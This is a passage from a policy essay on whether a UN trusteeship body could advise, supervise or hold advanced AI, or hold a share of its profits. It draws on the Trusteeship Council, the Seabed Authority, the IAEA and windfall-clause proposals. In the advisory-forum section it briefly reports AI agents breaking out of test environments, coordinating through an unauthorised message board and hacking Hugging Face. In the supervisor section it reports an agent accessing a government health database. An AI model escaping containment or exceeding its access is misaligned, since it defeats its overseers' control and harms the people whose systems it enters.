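The Authority does better than the Trusteeship Council on control and enforcement, so "trustee for humanity" can be more than a title. It is no better, and arguably worse, at letting ordinary beneficiaries object, because a Palauan could at least petition the Council in person about their homeland.

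The first and last tests are also hard to pass together. If the most powerful states stay out, a trustee may not control the property in practice, as the Authority is finding in the Pacific. To get them to join, other governments usually have to offer them special seats and blocking votes, which make the trustee easier to capture. The United States was offered these in 1994 and has still not joined, but the blocking votes remain in the rules for the states that did.

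## Whether a trusteeship body could supervise or hold advanced AI

Very few people have proposed trusteeship for artificial intelligence, and only one published article seems to name the Trusteeship Council as trustee. In *The Opportunity in the Storm* (2025), Ramu Damodaran, the University for Peace's representative at the UN and a former editor of the *UN Chronicle*, calls AI "a terrain of the global commons", a source of global public goods and a means of dealing with global public risks. Damodaran asks whether a renewed Council could be trustee of all three categories, which come from Guterres's 2021 invitation to governments.

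Damodaran gives the renewed Council five functions. It would:

- concentrate on action and leave debate to the General Assembly;
- work from evidence that academic networks had gathered and condensed, so that it need not hear every expert itself;
- expect every country to carry out agreed measures at home, including regulation;
- consult international lenders and private funders about countries that would find it hard to join in, for instance because AI systems need water that they lack;
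- act as a "trustee of the future", using scientific projections to prevent harm.

SDG Action's earlier essay proposed the same five functions for the Council on climate change, in nearly the same words. Damodaran's version adds regulation, water and a few references to AI, but most of the UN offices the Council would bring together still deal with climate and the environment. The list does not cover access to AI models, model testing, or the chips that models run on. It describes a coordinator that could work on almost any global problem, and does not specify what the trustee would hold.

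The article is more useful on the role of companies. Damodaran argues that governments could set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fairly easily because they had complete control of atomic energy, whereas an AI agency would need other participants. He quotes an unnamed senior UN official who compared the big technology companies to the permanent members of the Security Council.

As the comparison implies, little can happen without the companies. But a permanent member's veto is a legal right that no other state can override, while a company has to obey the government of the country where it operates. The US or Chinese government could order its own developers to admit inspectors. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) proposes a UN body on AI that would let companies contribute to meetings but not vote, because companies,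 unlike governments, do not answer to citizens. Damodaran wants a "multi-stakeholder" Council but does not say whether companies would have a vote.

Some AI companies already describe themselves in the language of trusts. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and in 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to choose some of its directors. Humanity cannot sue either company for breach of trust. But OpenAI has faced more enforcement than anyone has proposed for a UN trustee. When it restructured in 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police charities in those states.

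### Whether AI is a commons

Economists call a resource a commons when it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for others, as with a fishery. An advanced AI model that its developer keeps private meets neither condition. The developer can keep people out, and using the model doesn't deplete it, although the computers that run it can serve only so many people at once.

| | Deep seabed | Private AI model | Released model weights | AI data centres |
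|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nobody | The developer | The developer may set licence terms, but anyone can have a copy | Companies and some governments |
| Place | Fixed | A few guarded sites | Anywhere | Fixed |
| Copying | Impossible | Easy for anyone who obtains the weights | Free | Slow and expensive, since somebody must make the chips |
| Useful life | Nodules take millions of years to form | Often months before a better model appears | Old copies keep working | Several years |
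| Whether a trustee could withdraw it | Yes, by refusing contracts | Yes, while every copy is guarded | No | Yes, by cutting off power or access |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 for anyone to download.

Moonshot cannot withdraw this model now that it has been released. A trustee could not withdraw it either, even with the full cooperation of Moonshot and the Chinese government, because copies are on computers in many countries and their owners can retrain them. A trustee would have to act before a release. The best open models are also only some months behind the best private ones, so if a trustee held the most advanced model in the world, one nearly as good would soon be available for download.

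A better argument for calling AI common property is that developers trained their models on the writing, pictures and software of millions of people. That may give the public a claim to some of the proceeds, but it does not make the model common property, just as a history book does not belong to everyone whose letters the historian read.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council's members in September 2026 that no country could contain AI's risks alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This makes AI a common concern, in the sense Malta used in the 1990s, rather than common heritage. An American or Chinese laboratory remains under national control, so a trustee could only watch and ask questions unless it had an agreement with the state in charge.

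Computing power is the part of AI most like a territory, because data centres stay in one place and use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. It is also very concentrated. The UN's scientific panel found that 75 per cent of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters were in the United States and 15 per cent were in China (Hossain 2026, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*). Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models. A trustee would therefore need agreements with the US and Chinese governments above all.

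### Three designs

A trusteeship body for AI could advise governments, supervise developers, or hold AI models or computers itself. The table shows how each design does on the five tests applied earlier to the Trusteeship Council and the Seabed Authority.

| Test | Advisory forum | Supervisor | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful control | None, and advice doesn't require it | Only over developers in states that sign | Over its own models or chips, but nobody else's |
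| Independent information | Published research, and whatever companies disclose | Good, if inspectors can run their own tests | Complete on its own systems, poor on rivals' |
| Enforcement | None | Depends on the signatories' laws and markets | It can switch off what it holds |
| Objections and answers | Countries can speak, but nobody has to reply | Petitions, with a named government to answer them | Would need a court with power over the holder |
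| Resistance to capture | Fair, since there is little to capture | Weak, because two states host most of the computing power | Weakest, because whoever captured it would have the AI |

### An advisory forum

The UN already has a two-part advisory forum for AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both parts to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a group of advisers to Guterres. The advisers thought an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew more serious, but they did not recommend one at that stage.

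One part is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027. The panel makes no policy recommendations. Bengio told reporters that they would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

The panel can still publish facts that a company would rather not discuss. In September it described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives the details. But the panel cannot demand a developer's records or test an unreleased model.

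The other part is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in which companies, academics and campaigners also take part. Its first full session was held over two days in Geneva in July 2026. The outcome was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas.

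That is slow for AI, where a leading model can be out of date by the next session. But the Dialogue reaches countries that no other AI meeting does. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion of AI before. The Center on International Cooperation thinks this breadth gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but is also its main difficulty, since agreement among so many countries tends to be limited to the least that all of them will accept.

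If the Trusteeship Council became a forum on AI, it would duplicate the panel and the Dialogue. Governments raised the same objection to Annan's forum for the environment in 1998. That objection would be fairer now, because the UN has only just created both bodies specifically for AI.

Neither of them, however, questions a particular government about its own annual report, which is what the Council did best. The General Assembly could add this by passing a resolution that invites each government hosting a leading developer to report every year on the systems built there, the tests done and any accidents. Other governments and members of the public could then question that government in an open session. No government would have to accept, but the United States did sign an agreement that required it to answer such questions about the Pacific Islands, and it answered them for more than four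 decades.

### A supervisor

The administering authority in a trusteeship agreement for AI could be the developer or its government. The government is the better choice because it can sign a treaty and compel a company to comply. The Seabed Authority relies on governments to do both.

An agreement would first have to define which systems it covered, perhaps by the computing power used in training or by performance on tests of dangerous abilities. The government would then answer a standard questionnaire each year, as administering authorities did, and report serious incidents within days. Inspectors would visit developers to check training records and the security of the weights, and to run their own tests. They could do this on the company's premises without taking a copy of the model, so there would be no extra copy to steal.

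Visits to AI developers would need firmer rules than visits to the trust territories, where the administering authority had to agree to the timing. A developer could finish training a model and start using it internally in less than a year, so a year's notice, which did little harm in an island territory, would be too long.

The usual precedent for supervising AI is the IAEA. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considered an organisation that would set standards for advanced AI, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues proposed a body modelled on parts of the IAEA, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Civil Aviation Organization. It would have an assembly of all member states, a smaller governing council (the IAEA's has 35 members and the aviation body's 36), technical commissions and a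 way to receive complaints. They wanted AI to be assessed at least once a year, because the climate panel's cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that most analyses also stress how different the two fields are. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the accounts. This method doesn't work for an AI model, which has no mass and can be stolen by copying it, leaving the original in place. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since few factories can make the best ones and large numbers of them are hard to conceal. Inspectors can count chips to learn how much computing a developer could do, but the count doesn't show what the developer used them for.

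The old membership formula, which used elected seats to balance administering and non-administering states, would adapt surprisingly well. If the United States, China, Britain and France signed agreements for developers on their soil, Russia would be the only permanent member without one, so the Assembly would elect three other members, making eight. If South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also signed, the Council would have twelve members, five of them elected, the same size as at the end of 1947. Governments with AI developers to protect would hold half the votes, so they could block any criticism by voting together. Countries without such developers would still have far more say than they have now.

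Applying the formula to AI would also require amending the Charter, because the formula covers only trust territories. Governments could copy it in a treaty outside the UN.

The strategic area, under which the United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, would be the worst part of the old trusteeship system to copy. Any government signing an AI agreement would probably ask for a similar exemption for military and intelligence systems. As AI becomes more powerful, a government could claim the exemption for more of it. UN talks have so far kept military uses largely separate. According to *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), when the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in September 2025, it discussed social, economic and scientific questions but left military ones aside.

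A supervisor would depend on the signatories to enforce its findings, but countries that buy AI also have some leverage. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to make market access depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Members of the Seabed Authority could similarly close their markets to minerals mined without its permission.

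A country that cuts off an AI service hurts the hospitals and firms that use it, and a small country would suffer more than the developer. The cutoff also would not stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded.

The petition system might be the most valuable thing a supervisor could inherit from the Trusteeship Council. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can raise this directly with the US government. A Barbadian bank or a Kenyan hospital in the same position would have more trouble getting a reply. An office that had to register the complaint, pass it to the responsible government and publish the answer would help. The Trusteeship Council handled petitions poorly, so the agreement would have to require proper answers.

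### A holder

A body that owned the models or the computers would be a trustee in the full sense. The nearest historical attempt began in January 1946, when the General Assembly's first resolution set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission to deal with the problems raised by atomic energy. The IAEA opened only in 1957, after the commission had failed, so Damodaran is wrong to describe the IAEA as the immediate response to those problems.

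That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the commission an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. Governments failed to create a body to hold atomic technology while only one country had the bomb, and eleven years later they settled for one to supervise it, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

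Several writers have since proposed designs for a joint international AI project. They differ on whether it would have rivals, who would control it and how much it would keep secret.

Ho and colleagues describe two versions. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" between governments and companies would develop or acquire advanced models and spread access to them. An "AI Safety Project" would give researchers from many countries the computers and models they need to study safety. The Collaborative could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and would have to compete with private developers for staff and chips. The Safety Project has a narrower aim and would not need to outpace other developers. Ho and colleagues concentrate on what the institutions would do and say much less about how their members would vote.

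*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, went furthest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would be "highly secure" and share the benefits among the states that signed. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis acknowledge that they do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

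*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, looks for voting rules in Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Votes followed investment, which gave the American member about 61 per cent at first. Important decisions needed support equal to the largest member's vote plus 12.5 percentage points, so the Americans could not make them alone. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The United States joined because it began with control, and it gave some of that up as others invested. A similar arrangement for AI would be more realistic than equal votes, but beneficiaries who could not afford to invest would have little influence.

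People also speak of a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN gives each member state one vote, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results and forbids work for military purposes. Publishing everything suits particle physics, but a body that held the weights of a dangerous model would lose control of them if it published them.

A closer precedent on security is Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium. The three governments supervise it through a committee that decides unanimously, and they restrict access to its centrifuge designs. Even so, A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took the designs to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. An advanced AI model could be copied onto a storage device, and a joint project would have staff and suppliers from several countries,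 any of whom could leak it.

Having a body hold advanced AI would also not remove the need for supervision. If the body were the only owner, as MAGIC would be, inspectors would need access to data centres everywhere to make sure that nobody else was secretly training a rival. If it were one owner among many, it would protect the world only from its own models. In both cases, joint ownership would be safe only if governments could agree on supervision.

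Holding computers would be easier than holding weights. A body can count its chips, meter their use and turn them off, and outsiders cannot copy chips as they can copy weights. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants in the Barbados summit proposed something similar on a small scale, with shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. The chips would need replacing every few years. A pool would help poorer countries to test and adapt models, but it would give them no power over the companies building the most advanced ones. The UN's regular budget is about $3.5 billion a year, and each of the largest American cloud companies spends many times that on data centres.

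The strongest reason for caution is that the trustee could be captured. Bengio warned the Security Council about three great threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. A single holder might reduce misuse by keeping models away from criminals, but it would increase the concentration of power. If a seabed trustee abused its position, other states could still refuse to buy the minerals, but courts, governments and the trustee's own members might be unable to restrain a trustee with far better AI than anyone else. Voting rules would not help much if the director or one powerful member could order the system to ignore them.

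### What governments have been willing to accept

Interest in AI at the UN has grown quickly. In September 2026, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022. France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

The heads of two AI companies asked that meeting for more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring abilities and risks, and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess the most advanced models. These requests cover much of what a supervisor would do, although neither man is reported to have asked for a trustee.

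Independent experts have gone further and called for a special session of the UN General Assembly. The Council of Presidents, an association of former Assembly presidents, commissioned a panel on AGI whose members included Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University. Jerome Glenn, who ran the 2022 survey of futurists, chaired it. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) says the panel thought AGI could arrive within this decade and recommended the session.

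Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* lists four proposals for the session to discuss: an observatory to give early warning, a system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The certification system would need something close to inspection. The agency was only to be studied, on the grounds that AGI is far more complex to manage than nuclear technology. None of the four proposals mentions the Trusteeship Council. Former presidents have contacts and prestige but no votes, and Glenn was still briefing them on the subject a year later, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

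The United States is the main obstacle to a trusteeship body for AI. In 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which was adopted without a vote. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected outright any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally, as Klare reported. Although the scientific panel has no power over anyone, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing it in February 2026, the only two countries to do so.

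The Trump administration has not softened its position. In September 2026 Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*) and said he would leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That month Trump also had several executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The industry is divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

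China is more open, at least in public, and does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, where China wanted it to be based, and China has promoted it since. China presented the organization mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. Neither aim would require Chinese developers to admit foreign inspectors, so China has not yet had to concede anything by supporting oversight. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates that the two powers were moving further apart in their diplomacy.

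On 23 November 2026, at the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to have it ready within a year, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

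Guterres was describing a supervisor for AI, or at least the beginnings of one. He had wanted to revive the Trusteeship Council in 2021, but is not reported to have suggested it for this role. His successor will have to persuade governments, so Hickok and colleagues are right that the choice of successor matters. The prospects are better in one respect than in 1998, when no government sponsored Annan's forum. Barbados and France are both working for AI safety rules, and some AI companies say they want them.

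Reviving the existing Council would do little to get round American opposition. Its five members include the two leading AI powers, and both would have to ratify any amendment that gave it authority over AI. If the Council only discussed AI, Britain, France and Russia could outvote the United States and China, but those three seem unlikely to agree, and the other two seem unlikely to listen. Barbados and every other country without a permanent seat on the Security Council would be excluded.

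The United States and China have meanwhile made a narrow deal on AI incidents. If they ever let a third party check what they tell each other, they will have accepted the central feature of a supervisor, even if they don't call it one. A trustee, however, would owe that information to everyone else as well as to the two governments.

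## Whether a trusteeship body could hold a share of AI's benefits

A trustee for humanity could hold some of the money that AI companies earn, or a right to use their models and computers, and pass that on without holding any AI itself. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technology this important. They separate this from any claim to a say in how the technology is governed, and leave open how the benefit should reach people. Both work at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives their own views.

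Money is much easier to hold in trust than an AI model. A trustee can count it, divide it and show the accounts to an outside auditor, without controlling what anyone builds. Stolen money would leave a shortfall in the accounts. A powerful state that captured the trustee would gain some money, but not an AI system better than everyone else's.

A trust fund can still lose its money. Nauru saved part of its phosphate income in a trust that was worth more than a billion Australian dollars in the early 1990s, but lost most of it within about fifteen years to bad investments, borrowing and fraud. A fund also does nothing to make AI safer. A trustee that depends on AI profits has a reason to want them to grow, so it would be a poor choice to supervise the companies as well.

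### Pledges to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, before any of them was likely to earn such profits. The rate would rise in steps, like an income tax, with the thresholds set as shares of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the slice between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the slice between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

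Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest. The total of $488 billion is a little under a tenth of its profits.

The promise would cost a company little when it signed. If the company had a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and then paid that sum every year, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million. That was about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Directors could therefore defend the promise to shareholders, much as they defend stock options that may one day be worth a great deal.

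The promise is cheap to make because the company will probably never have to keep it, but keeping it would be very expensive. Yelizarova points out in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits, and can put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI wealth, so the criticism comes from someone sympathetic to the idea.

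The steps also apply to each company separately, so the clause would raise a lot of money only if one company earned far more than the others. If world output is about $120 trillion, a single company would have to earn roughly $1.65 trillion a year to owe $100 billion. Two companies that split the same profits equally would owe about $14 billion between them.

OpenAI came closest to adopting the idea. It originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against shareholders' returns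 but doesn't oblige them to give away any profits.

Proposals for sharing AI's benefits have since shifted towards government action. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has asked whether everyone on earth could be born with a share in a fund. But the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* is aimed at policymakers who need a plan for economic disruption, and no longer relies on companies volunteering to share the benefits.

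### Shares held by a foundation

When OpenAI dropped the cap, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and received ordinary shares. In October 2025 it held about 26 per cent of the company, plus rights to more. Its interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Equity made up $140.2 billion of this, and rights to shares made up $26.8 billion.

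This is the largest sum anyone now holds for a purpose close to humanity's benefit from AI, and it comes with enforceable duties. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. It must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission, and members of its board must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year. A court in San Francisco decides disputes between the two sides about the agreement.

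The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). So for this one charity, at least, an official can go to court on humanity's behalf, though only the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect that official.

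However, a person in Kenya or Barbados has no right to a payment from the foundation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and its directors can pursue that mission in almost any way they think sensible. The California agreement also records that the foundation's assets in that state "benefit the People of California". In 2025 the foundation gave away about $41 million. Nearly all of this went to 208 nonprofits across the United States, for purposes such as training young people and supporting veterans' mental health, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported.

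The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, partly on medical research and protection against biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). Cures would help people everywhere, but $1 billion is only 0.6 per cent of the foundation's assets. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* If the rule applied, the foundation would have to spend about $8.4 billion a year, or roughly a dollar for every person in the world.

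Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which partly excuses the foundation for not spending more. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. A listing would make the foundation's holding much easier to sell.

Critics worry more about independence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes other nonprofits' unease about the foundation's close ties to the company. Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the outcome as still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the company's first plan. It particularly welcomes the rule that directors must put the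 mission before shareholders in decisions about safety and security.

The foundation also holds almost all its wealth in one company. If a rival wins most of the market, AI could put millions of people out of work while the shares that were supposed to benefit them lose their value. A trustee for humanity would do better to own a small stake in every large AI company.

### Levies and public wealth funds

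Unlike foundations and campaign groups, governments can make companies pay. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways governments could share the proceeds abroad. They could tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or they could create a global fund together. The fund might receive contributions, or a group of governments might buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A fund that owned shares would grow with the companies, so it would have the most to pay out when AI was disrupting the economy most.

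Yelizarova also proposes a levy on companies that use AI. A large employer that replaced much of its workforce with AI would have to pay into a global fund to keep its access to advanced models. Developers would enforce this by refusing service to companies that didn't pay. But each developer would be tempted to win customers by serving those companies anyway, so the levy would need legal backing.

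Public dividends already work on a small scale. Alaska pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 in a typical year from a fund built on oil revenue. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up. The Cherokee payments have firmer legal protection, since Alaska's legislature can reduce the dividend when the state is short of money. In both places, though, one government controls the source of the money and knows who its members are, and no government is in that position for all of humanity.

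The AI versions have mostly been national too. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large companies give shares to a fund that would pay American citizens. The policy ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) include a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. OpenAI's charter commits it to benefiting all of humanity, but the fund it has so far proposed would cover only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population.

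### Computing power and models instead of cash

Some benefits reach people without a fund. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt royalty-free after one of its engineers invented it in 1959. Developers do something similar when they publish model weights. But somebody has to pay for the computers and electricity each time a model runs, and two billion people have no internet access.

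In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), advisers to UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended an independently governed global fund for AI. Governments and companies would contribute money, computing time, models and data. The fund would use these to help developers in countries without their own facilities, and would pay for testing tools and shared data sets.

The advisers expected the fund to put "a floor under the AI divide" but not to close it. None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training big AI models was in a developing country, and the advisers thought it unrealistic to promise access to machines that even rich countries struggled to get.

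Progress on the fund has been slower than on the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, which already exist. In September 2024 governments asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that he has recently called for a global fund, so nearly two years later he was still trying to persuade governments to set one up. The regional chip pools discussed in Barbados in November 2026 would serve much the same purpose.

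Access to AI can be worth more to a poor country than its price suggests. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. But they also caution that markets may spread AI quickly without help, since prices are falling and anyone can download good models, and that wider access to the most capable systems gives more people the chance to misuse them. The Oxford paper *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* therefore combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

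The provider can also withdraw access, so a country that runs its hospitals or tax office on a donated service may have to do what the donor wants. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses how far the rivalry between the United States and China already shapes where AI's benefits go. Cash leaves recipients freer and partly answers Bain's complaint that a trustee claims to know what is good for other people, because recipients can decide for themselves how to use it.

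### What $100 billion a year would pay

Suppose a fund receives $100 billion a year, has no running costs and divides all of it equally among 8.2 billion people. Each person would get about $12 a year, enough to pay for less than three weeks of the ChatGPT subscription.

If the fund pays only the poorest billion people, each gets $100 a year, or 27 cents a day. About one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. For someone living on $3, an extra 27 cents would raise their income by at least 9 per cent, and probably more, because the $3 figure is adjusted for local prices and a dollar buys more in a poor country.

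The choice between these two divisions depends partly on why people have a claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that human rights entitle people to essential goods, but accept that this argument, which favours the poorest, no longer applies once basic needs are met. They also argue that every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world have built up over centuries. That supports paying everybody, including the rich, though perhaps not equally.

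Delivery costs are a practical reason to start with the poorest. If each payment cost a dollar to deliver, that would use up 8 per cent of the equal dividend but only 1 per cent of the $100 payment. But the fund would have to identify the poorest billion, which would cost money and cause disputes. Yelizarova suggests beginning with the poorest communities and extending the payments as the fund grows.

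The profits needed to raise $100 billion depend on the rate of contribution. The last column again assumes world output of $120 trillion.

| Share of AI profits contributed | AI profits needed each year | Profits as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $10 trillion | 8.3 per cent |
| 5 per cent | $2 trillion | 1.7 per cent |
| 10 per cent | $1 trillion | 0.8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | $500 billion | 0.4 per cent |
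| 50 per cent | $200 billion | 0.2 per cent |

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the company handed over all of that revenue, before paying any expenses, it would fill half the fund. Chipmakers are a better source at present. Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion in the year to January 2025, so a levy on only the companies developing models would miss much of the money.

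A fund that paid out only its investment returns would need $2.5 trillion of assets to distribute $100 billion a year at a return of 4 per cent. That is about fifteen times what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025.

Divided equally among everyone in the world, $100 billion would be only about twelve dollars each, but it would be a large addition to foreign aid. The main donor governments gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024. The sum is useful if somebody decides where it should go, which makes the choice of trustee more important.

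### Who should hold the money

The five tests used earlier for trustees are easier to apply to a fund than to AI itself. The table compares a fund run by a UN body, a fund created by its own treaty, and a private foundation like OpenAI's.

| Test | UN body | Treaty fund | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lawfully controls | Whatever donors give it | Levies fixed by the treaty | Its own shares |
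| Who sees the accounts | UN auditors and member states, but they can't inspect the companies' books | Members, whose tax offices can check what companies owe | Attorneys general; the public sees tax filings |
| Who can compel payment | Nobody, unless the Security Council orders it | Each member, under its own law | The foundation already owns the shares and appoints the company's board |
| Who can sue | Almost nobody, since the UN has immunity in national courts | Beneficiaries, if the treaty allows it | Mainly the attorneys general |
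| Who decides the division | Member states, with pressure from large donors | Members, probably with extra votes for the states whose companies pay | The foundation's directors |

The UN has handled compulsory payments before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq pay a share of its oil revenue into a fund for the war's victims. The UN Compensation Commission paid $52.4 billion from the fund to about 1.5 million claimants before finishing its work in 2022. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member protected it. The United States could veto any similar order to American AI companies, so a UN fund for AI would depend on voluntary contributions.

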